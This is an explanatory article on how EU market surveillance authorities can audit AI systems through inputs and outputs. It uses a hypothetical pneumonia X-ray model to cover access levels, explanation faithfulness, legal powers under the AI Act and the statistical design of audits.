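# Input-output auditing of AI systems by market surveillance authorities

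## What is input-output auditing?

In input-output auditing, an auditor chooses inputs, feeds them to an AI system, records the outputs, and draws conclusions only from these inputs and outputs. A financial supervisor can audit a credit-scoring system this way, and a health regulator can audit software that reads medical scans.

In the European Union, much of this work falls to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the market against EU law and can order their correction or withdrawal. These authorities have long checked goods such as toys and machinery. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, extends their work to AI, especially high-risk AI systems. These are systems that fall under the Act's listed uses or regulated product groups and must meet its strictest requirements. Most of those requirements bind the provider, the company or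 body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The authority usually examines a system after the provider has finished building it, and knows much less about it than the provider does.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system against criteria fixed in advance. By its definitions, a regulator is a third-party auditor because the company under audit does not hire it. Some criteria are easy to fix in advance, such as a requirement that a diagnostic model classify 95% of a set of scans correctly. It is much harder to set a pass mark for whether the model reaches the diagnosis for the right reason, and most of the difficulties with input-output auditing stem from this problem.

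### A trained model as a function

A trained model is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, performs a fixed series of calculations on them, and outputs numbers. For example, a hypothetical model might receive a chest X-ray and report the probability that the patient has pneumonia. A greyscale X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels is a list *x* of 50,176 brightness values. The model computes *p* = *f*(*x*), where *p* is the probability of pneumonia, between 0 and 1. The exact function *f* depends on the model's weights, the numbers (often millions of them) that training adjusts.

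Such a model learns to detect pneumonia from examples, without anyone writing a rule for it. During training, software compares the model's probabilities with the labels that doctors gave to thousands of past X-rays, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Any image feature that helps predict the labels can influence the output, even if it has nothing to do with lungs.

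Pneumonia often appears on an X-ray as an opacity, a whitish area where fluid has replaced air. X-rays also carry markers, small letters or codes near the edge of the image, and some of these identify the hospital. Suppose that most of the pneumonia cases in the training data came from one hospital with a busy emergency department. Its marker then predicts the label, although it has no medical bearing on the diagnosis. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. The finished model might respond to the opacity, to the marker, or to both. The following invented outputs show how the three possibilities would look from outside:

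| X-ray contains | Model using opacity only | Model using marker only | Model using both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity and marker | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Opacity, no marker | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Marker, no opacity | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the authority's test images share the pattern of the training data, nearly all of them belong in the top or bottom row, where the three models agree, so all three would get the same accuracy score. To tell the models apart, the auditor has to find or make images that belong in the middle rows.

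An auditor cannot test a real model on every possible input. For greyscale images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 120,000 digits. Auditors therefore always test a tiny sample of inputs, chosen partly on the basis of their guesses about what might go wrong.

### Levels of access

How much an auditor can do depends on what the provider hands over. The vocabulary here follows *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which adapted some of its terms from software testing and security.

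An input-output audit needs only black-box access, which is the ability to choose inputs and see outputs. With it, an authority can submit the same X-ray twice, once intact and once with the marker painted out, and compare the two probabilities.

Grey-box access adds limited information about the system's inner workings. For example, the provider might release the activations of one layer, which are intermediate numbers the network computes when turning an image into a probability. An auditor could then check whether removing the marker changes those numbers, even if it barely changes the final probability. The boundary between black-box and grey-box access depends on what the product normally outputs. The pneumonia model shows every user a probability, so an auditor needs only black-box access to see it. A chatbot outputs text, and Casper and colleagues classify the probabilities with which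 it selects that text as grey-box information.

White-box access is full access to a model's weights, internal activations and gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input value changed very slightly. With white-box access, an auditor can calculate the gradient for all 50,176 pixels of an X-ray in a single pass back through the network. An auditor with black-box access could approximate the same figures by altering one pixel at a time, but this would take some 50,000 queries. White-box access also lets the auditor fine-tune the model, that is, train it further to see what changes. Casper and colleagues add a variant, "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its weights.

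Outside-the-box access covers information about how people built and used the system: its training data, source code, documentation, and the provider's own test results. An auditor with the training data can count how many of the pneumonia images carry the hospital's marker. Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access, so an authority could have all of the model's weights without having seen any training images, or the reverse.

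Source code belongs outside the box because reading it does not reveal what a neural network has learned. In conventional software, the code is the mechanism, and someone who reads it can work out what the program will do. For neural networks, Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, separate the architecture that programmers specify before training from the structure that emerges during training. The programmers choose the number of layers, the connections between units and the learning algorithm, but not what the network learns to respond to. A provider could run identical code on X-rays from two hospital groups and get one model that depends on the marker and one that ignores it.

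### Three meanings of "why"

Suppose the model reports 0.90 for a patient and the treating doctor asks why. The doctor could be asking at least three things.

One question is which features of the input changed the output, such as whether the probability would have been lower without the marker or without the opacity. Input-output evidence addresses this question directly, because the auditor can submit an altered image and compare the outputs. But Casper and colleagues warn that many black-box methods for explaining decisions do not reliably identify causal relationships between inputs and outputs, so the quality of the evidence depends heavily on which images the auditor picks and how the auditor alters them.

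The doctor could also be asking which internal computation produced the number. Two networks could match in every row of the table above even though one contains units that respond to the shape of the hospital's letter and the other contains units that respond to any bright patch in that corner. Their outputs would diverge once a hospital started using a different bright label. Kästner and Crook discuss a real case, CLIP, an image model trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the image as a phone. An explanation that highlights the label correctly identifies the feature that mattered, but it does not explain why CLIP relied on the label rather than the apple. Researchers made progress on that question by looking inside the model, where they found units that respond both to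 images and to text. Input-output tests can rule out any computation that would have given different outputs on the test images, but they cannot distinguish among the ones that remain.

In a third reading, the question is why training made the model this way. For the X-ray model, the answer would lie in how the provider collected its images, and the evidence is outside the model. But training data alone are not enough to explain the model. *Auditing AI*, an article on how much access auditors need, points out that the same dataset can produce both discriminatory and non-discriminatory systems, depending on how developers use it. Similarly, a marker on most of the pneumonia images proves that a shortcut was available in the data, but someone has to test the finished model to learn whether it uses that shortcut.

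Questions about the provider's conduct belong with this third reading. Cen and Alur consider black-box access the minimum for a meaningful audit, but accept that it cannot reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice. For example, two providers could sell models with identical outputs even if one knew about the marker and the other never noticed it.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and localisation

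Providers sometimes supply an explanation with the output. For images, this is often a saliency map, a heatmap drawn over the image that shows each pixel's attribution. The attribution is a number meant to measure how much the pixel contributed to the output. People judge saliency maps by several standards, which are easy to confuse, and the same map can meet one and fail another.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what actually influenced the model's output. Suppose the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.20 when an auditor paints out the marker, but stays at 0.90 when the auditor paints out the opacity. A heatmap that highlights the marker is then faithful, while one that highlights only the lung is not. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a related notion, "explanation accuracy". In the passage that Casper and colleagues quote, an explanation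 is accurate if it gives the true reason for the output, correctly describes the process inside the system, or both. This wording combines two of the questions above, which features influenced the output and what the system computed internally, so an explanation could be accurate about the marker's influence and contain no information about the process.

Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation looks right to a human expert, whether or not it is faithful. A radiologist would examine an opacity in the lower right lung, so a heatmap centred on it will look right to them even if the probability came entirely from the marker.

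Localisation is the overlap between a saliency map and the region an expert has marked as diseased. Suppose a radiologist outlines an area of 2,000 pixels, and 1,500 of the map's 2,000 brightest pixels fall inside it. One common measure divides the shared area by the combined area, here 1,500 by 2,500, which gives 0.6. A map that highlights only the corner marker scores zero, even though it is the faithful map if the marker drove the output. Researchers can calculate localisation whenever they have an expert's outline, but they have no equivalent outline for faithfulness because nobody knows in advance which pixels the model used.

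### Where the phrase comes from

In April 2021 the European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, which would give market surveillance authorities access to source code. Google objected in its response to the Commission's consultation. "There will always be better methods for verifying the performance of an AI system" than direct access to source code, it wrote, giving "input/output auditing" as an example. Casper and colleagues quote this sentence in a footnote and call the claim unsubstantiated. Later in their article they cite the same submission as an example of industry lobbying to limit external auditors to black-box access. The quoted sentence is narrower, since it rejects only source code as a means of verifying performance and doesn't mention weights or training data.

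Google had a reasonable point about performance in the ordinary sense. An authority that wants to know how often the pneumonia model misses a case should test it on X-rays with known diagnoses, and reading the training code would be a poor substitute. But "always" is harder to defend. If the code crops the edges off every X-ray before the image reaches the model, reading those few lines would prove that the marker cannot affect any output, which no finite number of queries could do.

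*Recommendations for Regulating AI*, an undated Google policy paper separate from the 2021 submission, makes a broader case. It treats transparency as a means to accountability and trust, and argues that disclosing source code may give little insight into why a system made a given decision, while exposing the system to abuse and putting privacy and intellectual property at risk. It also raises concerns about copyright, client contracts and privacy if disclosure of training datasets were compulsory. Google would instead give regulators performance figures on standard test datasets, including the frequency of different errors and a comparison with human performance. Independent auditors would periodically examine a company's governance processes, and organisations that deploy AI in high-risk settings would keep input and output records so that investigators could reconstruct serious incidents.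 These measures would give an authority considerable information about the X-ray model, but the performance figures would expose the marker only if the test dataset included enough images from the middle rows of the table.

Other companies and associations also objected to source-code access. The *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), signed by the Polish employers' association ZPP and others, called the requirement disproportionate as then drafted. The final Act kept source-code access, subject to conditions, and opposition continued. In its *Digital simplification package AI* (June 2025), the European technology association DIGITALEUROPE asked for the removal of the source-code provisions. The German association Bitkom (2025) listed "unjustified access to source code" among the burdens it wanted legislators to eliminate.

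There is now a similar argument about model weights. In April 2026 the software industry group BSA objected to rules that would let regulators demand the weights of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission handles this matter, not market surveillance authorities. BSA argued that weights are trade secrets and attractive targets for hostile states and organised crime. It pointed to alternatives in the EU's code of practice for such models: access through a programming interface, testing on the developer's premises, or secure hardware. Such an arrangement could amount to de facto white-box access or to ordinary black-box testing, depending on which analyses the developer permits.

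## What may an authority test, and when may it look inside?

Two EU laws set out what a market surveillance authority may do with an AI system. Regulation 2019/1020 is the general law on market surveillance and covers products from toys to lifts. The AI Act applies it to AI systems and adds rules on access to data sets and source code. An authority that suspected the pneumonia model of relying on the hospital's marker would probably start by obtaining and testing the product. It would then ask the provider for documents and data, and request source code only if the earlier steps did not show whether the model relied on the marker.

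### Obtaining and testing the product

Article 14(4) of Regulation 2019/1020, in the consolidated text published by the European Union (2024), lists the minimum powers that every member state must give its market surveillance authorities. They can open investigations on their own initiative and inspect premises unannounced. They can also acquire product samples, including under a cover identity, and reverse-engineer them to look for evidence of non-compliance.

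For the pneumonia model, a sample would be a licence or a user account. Buying it under a cover identity stops the provider from preparing a special version for the inspector, but a covert purchase is harder with hospital software than with a toy because the seller usually signs a contract with the hospital and connects the software to the hospital's image archive. The authority may therefore need a hospital's help.

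Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets authorities carry out unannounced inspections and sampling remotely. An official could therefore send X-rays to a cloud service from an office and record the probabilities it returns. This black-box access is enough to test the marker's effect.

Reverse engineering could yield more, depending on how the provider delivers the product. If the software runs on the hospital's own computers, the installation probably includes the file containing the model's weights, and a specialist may be able to extract it unless the provider has encrypted it. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the authority receives only the outputs.

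Authorities must use these powers in proportion to the actual or potential harm, and a member state may require them to apply to a court first. If the provider presents test reports or certificates from an accredited assessment body, authorities must take due account of them.

The authority can order a correction without proving why the model fails. Under Article 16 of the same Regulation, it must act if a product is liable to compromise users' health or safety when used as intended or in foreseeable conditions, or if the product breaches the EU law that applies to it. If the model misses many cases of pneumonia at hospitals with a different marker, the misses can be grounds for action whatever their internal cause. But Article 18 requires the authority to state the exact grounds for any order and, except in urgent cases, to give the provider at least 10 working days to respond. The provider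 may contest the test images and how the authority altered them, so the authority would need to keep the images and record the alterations.

### Requesting documents and data

Article 14(4) also lets authorities require documents, technical specifications, and data or information on a product's compliance and technical aspects. This includes "access to embedded software", as far as they need it to assess compliance. They can also ask which other products share the same technical characteristics, which would matter if the provider sold the pneumonia model under several names.

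Article 74(12) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets (the European Commission's *Article 74* page has the current wording). Developers use validation data to compare versions of a model during development, and testing data to measure how well the finished model performs. The access must be relevant and limited to what the authority needs for its tasks. It can be remote, subject to security safeguards, so an authority might analyse patients' X-rays without taking copies away.

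Article 74(12) does not require the authority to test the model first. An authority could ask for the training images at the start, count how many pneumonia cases carry the marker, and use that count to decide which altered images to test. It could also check whether the provider's testing data came from the same hospitals as its training data. If it did, a high accuracy score would be little help in determining whether the model relies on the shortcut.

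### Source code as a last resort

Article 74(13) sets a stricter rule for source code. The authority must make a reasoned request, and two conditions must hold. First, the authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which cover matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Second, "testing or auditing procedures and verifications" based on the provider's data and documentation must have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

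Under the second condition, the authority must test the system before it can ask for source code. The wording is ambiguous, because the phrase about the provider's data and documentation could describe all the earlier checks, including the tests, or only the "verifications". On the first reading, the authority would have to work through the provider's material before asking for code. On the second, tests on X-rays that the authority collected itself would also count. An input-output audit fits either reading if the authority also examines what the provider has handed over.

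The word "or" also matters, because an authority cannot test every possible X-ray and so could never literally exhaust input-output testing. It can more realistically show that tests have proved insufficient. Suppose that painting out the marker changes none of the outputs on 500 images, but the documentation doesn't explain how the software prepares images for the model. The authority still cannot rule out an effect on other images, so it could argue that it needs the image-preparation code to see whether the software removes the edges of every X-ray. If painting out the marker had instead sharply lowered the probability on many images, the authority would already have its evidence and would struggle to show that it needed the code.

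The law firm CMS argues in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* that source-code access would be disproportionate, or even unfeasible, in almost all cases, because the code may be enormous, change continuously and be too difficult for most authorities to interpret. These are good reasons not to demand an entire codebase, but they are weaker against a request for the few files that prepare the images. An authority that lacks the expertise can also bring in specialists.

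### Do trained weights count as source code?

The Act doesn't define source code. In ordinary usage, the term means instructions that programmers write, which would exclude weights. An authority could obtain all of the provider's code and still be unable to run the pneumonia model, let alone examine its activations.

The Act's rules for notified bodies support this narrow meaning. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has designated to assess certain products before they go on sale. Under Annex VII, in the European Commission's online edition, a notified body that is dissatisfied with the provider's tests must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model and its "relevant parameters". Parameters include weights, so this is much closer to white-box access. The legislators could evidently have named trained models in Article 74(13) too,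 but it refers only to source code.

A notified body can look further inside the system than a market surveillance authority can, but it must first pass a slightly stricter test. It must show that all other reasonable means of verification "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient", while a market surveillance authority needs to show only one of the two. The full text of the point, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also makes access subject to EU law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

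A reasonable argument for wider access is that a market surveillance authority may have to check a product that a notified body has already approved, and it would be odd if the authority could see less than the body whose decision it was reviewing. Regulation 2019/1020 may give the authority access to a model's weights, because a file of weights installed with the product is arguably part of its "embedded software". A provider would reply that the AI Act's specific rule on source code takes priority over this general power.

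Reading "source code" narrowly, so that it excludes weights, could therefore help or hurt the authority. If the general power covers weights, the authority needs to show only that access is necessary and proportionate, without having tried everything else first. If the general power does not cover them, the authority may have no right to them. If weights do count as source code, the authority can obtain them under the last-resort conditions for source code. Until a court decides, an authority would be wise to run its tests first and explain in its request what they failed to establish.

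### Tests that other bodies request, and patients' right to an explanation

A market surveillance authority may also have to organise a test at the request of another public body. Article 77 covers bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as those that enforce equality law. Suppose an equality body suspects that the pneumonia model misses more cases in women than in men. It can request the relevant documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider if necessary. If the documentation is insufficient, paragraph 3, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77*, lets the equality body make a reasoned request for technical testing. The authority must organise the test within a reasonable time and closely involve the equality body.

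Until July 2026, the right to documentation covered only the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act to simplify its application, removed that restriction. The change appears to bring diagnostic devices within Article 77.

Patients have a much narrower right. Article 86 lets a person affected by certain decisions obtain an explanation from the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. A hospital could meet that duty without knowing what produced the model's score, by explaining that a radiologist considered the score alongside the patient's symptoms. The right applies only to decisions based on systems listed in Annex III, so it does not cover an ordinary diagnostic device,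 which is classified as high-risk under a different provision. Article 86 does not give the market surveillance authority access to the model.

### How the rules apply to the chest X-ray model

Software that informs a diagnosis is usually a medical device under Regulation 2017/745, the EU's medical device law, which generally places it in class IIa or higher. A notified body must assess devices in these classes before sale. The AI Act treats an AI product as high-risk if one of the product laws listed in its Annex I covers the product and requires third-party assessment. The pneumonia model would therefore be both a medical device and a high-risk AI system.

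Under Article 74(3), the authority that already supervises medical devices would normally also enforce the AI Act, although a member state may choose another authority if it ensures that the authorities coordinate. In Germany, existing structures for medical devices will take on the AI Act tasks unless legislation provides otherwise, according to *Market surveillance* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the telecommunications and energy regulator. The Bundesnetzagentur itself handles fields that have no such structures.

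Medical device law also affects what happens after a test. Article 79 of the AI Act sets out a procedure for AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority evaluates whether the system complies with the Act and, if it does not, orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days, or sooner if the relevant product law sets a shorter deadline. Article 74(4) replaces this procedure with the product law's own where that law already offers equivalent protection. For the pneumonia model, the authority would probably use the medical device procedure, which also begins with an evaluation and can end in withdrawal or recall.

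Before sale, the notified body should examine much of the same evidence. The 2026 amendments confirm that the Annex VII provisions on testing and access to trained models form part of the assessment of medical devices. Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, expects in its position paper *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that its members will need access to manufacturers' data sets and, if necessary, to independent data sets for additional tests. Independent data would be especially useful for the pneumonia model, because the marker would no longer be associated with the disease in X-rays from new hospitals.

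Regulation 2026/1744 also requires the Commission to adopt rules by 2 August 2027 that specify where equivalent requirements in product law may replace those in the AI Act. These rules could narrow what an authority checks in a medical device under the AI Act, for example on risk management or data quality. They cannot limit the access rights in Article 74, which is not among the provisions the Commission may restrict.

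### What an authority can enforce in December 2026

The AI Act's enforcement powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, including medical devices. An authority can already enforce the Act's prohibitions, such as the ban on certain manipulative systems, and some transparency duties, but these have little bearing on a chest X-ray model.

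The delay probably affects access too. Article 74(12) and (13) apply to "high-risk AI systems", and the Regulation postponed the rules that define this category. A provider could therefore object that its product is not yet high-risk in law. The objection is stronger for source code, because an authority can obtain it only if it needs the code to assess requirements that do not yet apply.

For now, an authority would have to rely on medical device law, which requires software to be reliable and to perform in line with its intended use. The general powers in Regulation 2019/1020 supplement that law where it has no more specific rule. The position for the pneumonia model is roughly as follows:

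| Power | Legal basis | Available now? |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a sample and test it | Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14(4)(j) | Yes, to check compliance with medical device law |
| Require technical documents and information | Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14(4)(a) | Yes |
| Examine embedded software | Regulation 2019/1020, Article 14(4)(a) | Yes, if necessary; unclear whether this includes weights |
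| Full access to training, validation and testing data | AI Act, Article 74(12) | Doubtful before 2 August 2028 |
| Access to source code | AI Act, Article 74(13) | Almost certainly not before 2 August 2028 |

Even after August 2028, many devices will remain outside the high-risk duties. If the pneumonia model is placed on the EU market before that date, the duties will apply only once the provider changes its design significantly. According to the Regulation's preamble, this exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. A provider could keep selling an unchanged model for years, although retraining it on new images might count as a significant change. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, and this deadline could apply to systems for public hospitals if they count as public authorities.

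The delay is partly due to the late preparation of harmonised standards, according to the Regulation's preamble. If a provider follows one of these European standards, its product is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Without such standards, an authority has to decide for itself what the Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" means for a pneumonia model, and how much the marker may affect the output. The Regulation also requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together.

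### The proposal to move medical devices within the Act

A further reform could remove most of the AI Act's rules for medical devices before they apply. On 16 December 2025, the Commission published COM(2025) 1023, a proposal to simplify medical device law. Among other changes, it would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B. EU lawmakers instead write comparable requirements into the laws governing those products. Regulation 2026/1744 moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

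The proposal is not yet law. Negotiations were still under way in September 2026, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. Parliament's public health committee has since approved changes that keep most of the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council, which represents the member states, must also agree to the final text.

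The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing and certification companies, warned against the move in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Some of its members assess medical devices, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. But the move would also affect audits, because Article 74 would no longer apply to the pneumonia model and the authority would lose its explicit right to training data and source code. It would keep its general powers under Regulation 2019/1020, including sampling and access to embedded software. Lawmakers could add the AI Act's technical requirements to medical device law later, but those requirements cover how providers build and document systems, so a right to the training data would need a separate provision.

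### The AI Office's wider powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has clearer powers over the systems it supervises. Under the new Article 75a, it can order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems" and to retain relevant data. It can also appoint outside experts and question staff during inspections. National authorities can require technical information, but neither Article 14(4) nor Article 74 gives them an equally explicit power to demand explanations of an AI system.

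It is unclear how far "access" extends. The AI Office can also request source code under Article 74(13), but under the preamble to Regulation 2026/1744 it should not use a general power to get around the limits on a more specific one. A company could therefore argue that the last-resort conditions still apply to code. The dispute over weights would remain, since Article 75a doesn't mention them either.

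These powers do not cover the pneumonia model. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, or on one from the same corporate group, but not systems related to products covered by Annex I. The X-ray software would therefore be excluded even if the provider had built it on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office is also responsible for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The Regulation makes no exception for Annex I products there, but software sold to hospitals would not normally be part of such a platform or search engine.

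### Authorities' capacity and record

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their market surveillance authorities. A country with several must also name one as its single point of contact. In April 2026, the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a contact for only 8 of the 27 member states, and three of those designations had yet to be finally adopted. Germany and France had no entry.

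CMS nevertheless counted around 2,000 notified authorities, including the Greek recycling agency and a regional economic inspectorate in Madeira, along with 208 bodies that protect fundamental rights. The figures are compatible because most countries already had many authorities for particular products. The total reflects how widely EU countries spread responsibility for product safety, and is a poor guide to how many officials could design a test for a diagnostic model. Neither figure measures specialist staff or laboratories. The Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate resources and staff who understand AI, but the preamble to the 2026 Regulation cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

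Authorities can share testing facilities and evidence, so they don't each need a complete laboratory. Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate EU-level structures to support AI testing. Under Regulation 2019/1020, their tasks include testing products at an authority's request and developing new methods of analysis. An authority without machine-learning specialists could ask such a structure to run the marker test. Authorities can also use evidence from another member state without further formalities. If an authority in one member state finds a product non-compliant, those in other member states must presume the same, unless one of them reaches the opposite conclusion through its own investigation. One well-equipped medical device authority could therefore produce evidence for authorities across the EU to use.

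Authorities cannot yet test diagnostic models against the AI Act's high-risk requirements, because those requirements do not apply to medical devices until August 2028. Until then, any test must be based on medical device law, which already lets an authority compare a device's performance with its manufacturer's claims.

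## What can be measured from outputs alone?

An authority can use a system's outputs to estimate how often it is right and how uncertain that estimate is. To check a provider's claim about the pneumonia model, the authority needs only a user account and a set of X-rays with known diagnoses. Cen and Alur propose treating such a check as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for deciding between two competing statements using limited data.

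### Testing a claim

The authority first states the requirement as a number. Suppose the provider claims a sensitivity of at least 90%, meaning the model flags at least 90% of patients who have pneumonia. The claim also needs a threshold for flagging a patient, such as a reported probability of 0.50 or more, because a lower threshold would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. A complete test would therefore also set a minimum specificity, which is the share of patients without pneumonia whom the model does not flag. In Cen and Alur's notation, a model *f* complies with a requirement *g* if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. Here *g*(*f*) is 0.90 minus the model's true sensitivity.

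The authority then chooses a null hypothesis, the statement it will accept unless the data contradict it. Cen and Alur liken this to a legal presumption. The authority bears the burden of proof if the null hypothesis is that the model complies, while a null hypothesis of non-compliance shifts the burden to the provider and gives it a reason to hand over more data.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of hiring software. The city's rules require enough data to make an audit "statistically significant" but do not specify the null hypothesis. If the law presumes compliance, employers benefit from releasing as little data as possible, since scarce data cannot overturn the presumption. The requirement also makes no sense for software that is fair, because a significant result can reject a null hypothesis but cannot confirm it.

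EU law arguably divides the burden of proof between the provider and the authority. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, the provider must demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. Once it is on sale, an authority that orders a correction must state its grounds, so in practice the authority usually has to show that the system fails to meet them.

The authority should draw its sample of patients at random from the population that the claim covers, without letting the provider choose them. The cases must also be independent, so ten X-rays of the same patient do not count as ten cases. Cen and Alur point out that error rates have no meaning without such assumptions about how the evidence arose.

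The authority can err by rejecting a true claim or by letting a false one stand. Suppose it tests 200 patients with pneumonia and accepts at most a 5% risk of rejecting a true claim. A model with a true sensitivity of exactly 90% would miss 20 of these patients on average, and 28 or more in about 4% of such samples. The authority can therefore reject the claim if the model flags 172 patients or fewer. If the provider had to prove the claim instead, with at most a 5% risk of proving a false one, the model would have to flag at least 188.

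| Patients flagged, out of 200 | If the authority must disprove the claim | If the provider must prove the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 172 or fewer | Claim rejected | Claim not proved |
| 173 to 187 | Claim stands | Claim not proved |
| 188 or more | Claim stands | Claim proved |

If the model flags between 173 and 187 patients, the outcome depends on who bears the burden of proof. At 180 patients, exactly 90%, the claim would stand if it were presumed true until disproved, but would fail if it had to be proved. A claim that stands may still be false, since a model with a true sensitivity of only 85% would avoid rejection in about a third of such audits. The authority can reduce that risk only by testing more patients or by accepting a higher risk of rejecting true claims.

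The authority should fix the threshold, the null hypothesis and the error rates before it sees any outputs. Otherwise it could pick, even unintentionally, the version of the test that gives the result it expects.

### How many patients are enough?

The precision of a measured sensitivity depends on how many patients with the disease the authority included in the test. Statisticians usually report a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For a measured sensitivity of 90% on 200 patients, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 4 percentage points, either way. For 50 patients it extends about 8 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 98%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many patients.

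Some requirements concern failures that should almost never happen. Suppose the model does not fail in any of 300 independent cases. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The authority can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. To lower the bound to 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 cases without a failure.

Such bounds require sampling more patients when a condition is rare. If 2% of patients have the condition, an authority must sample about 15,000 patients at random to get 300 cases. Searching hospital records for confirmed cases would take less effort, but the records may contain mostly severe or obvious cases, which a model detects more easily.

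### Weak groups behind a good average

An AI system can perform well on average but poorly for one group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) calculates how large the gap could be. Published studies of one chest X-ray product gave an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients on average. If all the misses occurred among women, sensitivity would be 1 − 0.16 / 0.47, or 66%, for women and 100% for men. A group that made up only 14% of the patients could have every case missed without pulling the average below 84%. These arithmetical extremes assume that the disease is equally common in every group. They are not estimates of how the product performs, but an authority that sees only the average cannot rule them out.

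Published evidence rarely fills this gap. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 validation studies of commercial radiology AI and found only 77 that gave both patient numbers and results by sex, age or ethnicity. Official documents can also lack this detail. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* reports that none of the reviewed products approved in Japan came with results by age, sex or ethnicity. Three came with results by scanner manufacturer, and one of these, a lung nodule detector, had a sensitivity of 65% on one maker's equipment and 69% on another's.

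An authority could run the subgroup tests itself, but it would need data from many patients. Walston and colleagues calculate that measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points for each sex requires 139 women and 139 men with the disease. If 10% of patients have the disease, the study needs about 2,800 patients in total. Of 21 datasets used to validate tuberculosis detectors, 14 were probably too small for this comparison.

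Even a very large study can give uncertain results for small groups. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women, yet 25 of its 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 positive cases. In one group of 35, imaged on a particular manufacturer's machines, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI than with human readers alone, but the interval ran from 14.3 points lower to no difference. An authority could not responsibly order a correction based on that figure, but it would have good reason to collect more images from those machines.

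Sometimes the outputs show a clear weakness. In *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, researchers tested a product designed for adults on children, and it performed significantly better at ages 7 to 14 than at ages 2 to 6. A single average for all children would have hidden this difference. The researchers suspect that younger children's anatomy caused errors. For example, the thymus, a gland that is large in early childhood, can look like an enlarged heart.

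Testing many groups makes false alarms more likely. If an authority runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one even if the model has no weak group. Cen and Alur warn that using fresh data for each test does not solve this. The authority can set a stricter limit on the risk of a false alarm in each test, such as 0.25%, or treat the first round as a search and confirm any suspicious result on new patients. The stricter limit makes real weaknesses harder to detect, so it makes sense to name a few important groups in advance.

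### What makes a sample misleading

The intervals above account only for chance. They do not widen if the sample is wrong in some other way, so an authority can get a very precise figure that is badly misleading.

Test images may have been in the training data. The model may then do well because it was trained on those images, and its score is weak evidence of how it will perform on new patients. Public X-ray collections are particularly risky because many developers train on them. An authority with access to the training data can search it for duplicates and for other images of the same patients. Without that access, it can test the model on X-rays that hospitals took after the provider released the version under test.

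The diagnoses used as the reference can also be wrong. If 10 of the 200 pneumonia patients in the earlier example were in fact healthy, a model that correctly flags 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients would flag 171 of the 190 real cases and 1 of the 10 healthy patients. The total of 172 would be just low enough for the authority to reject a true claim.

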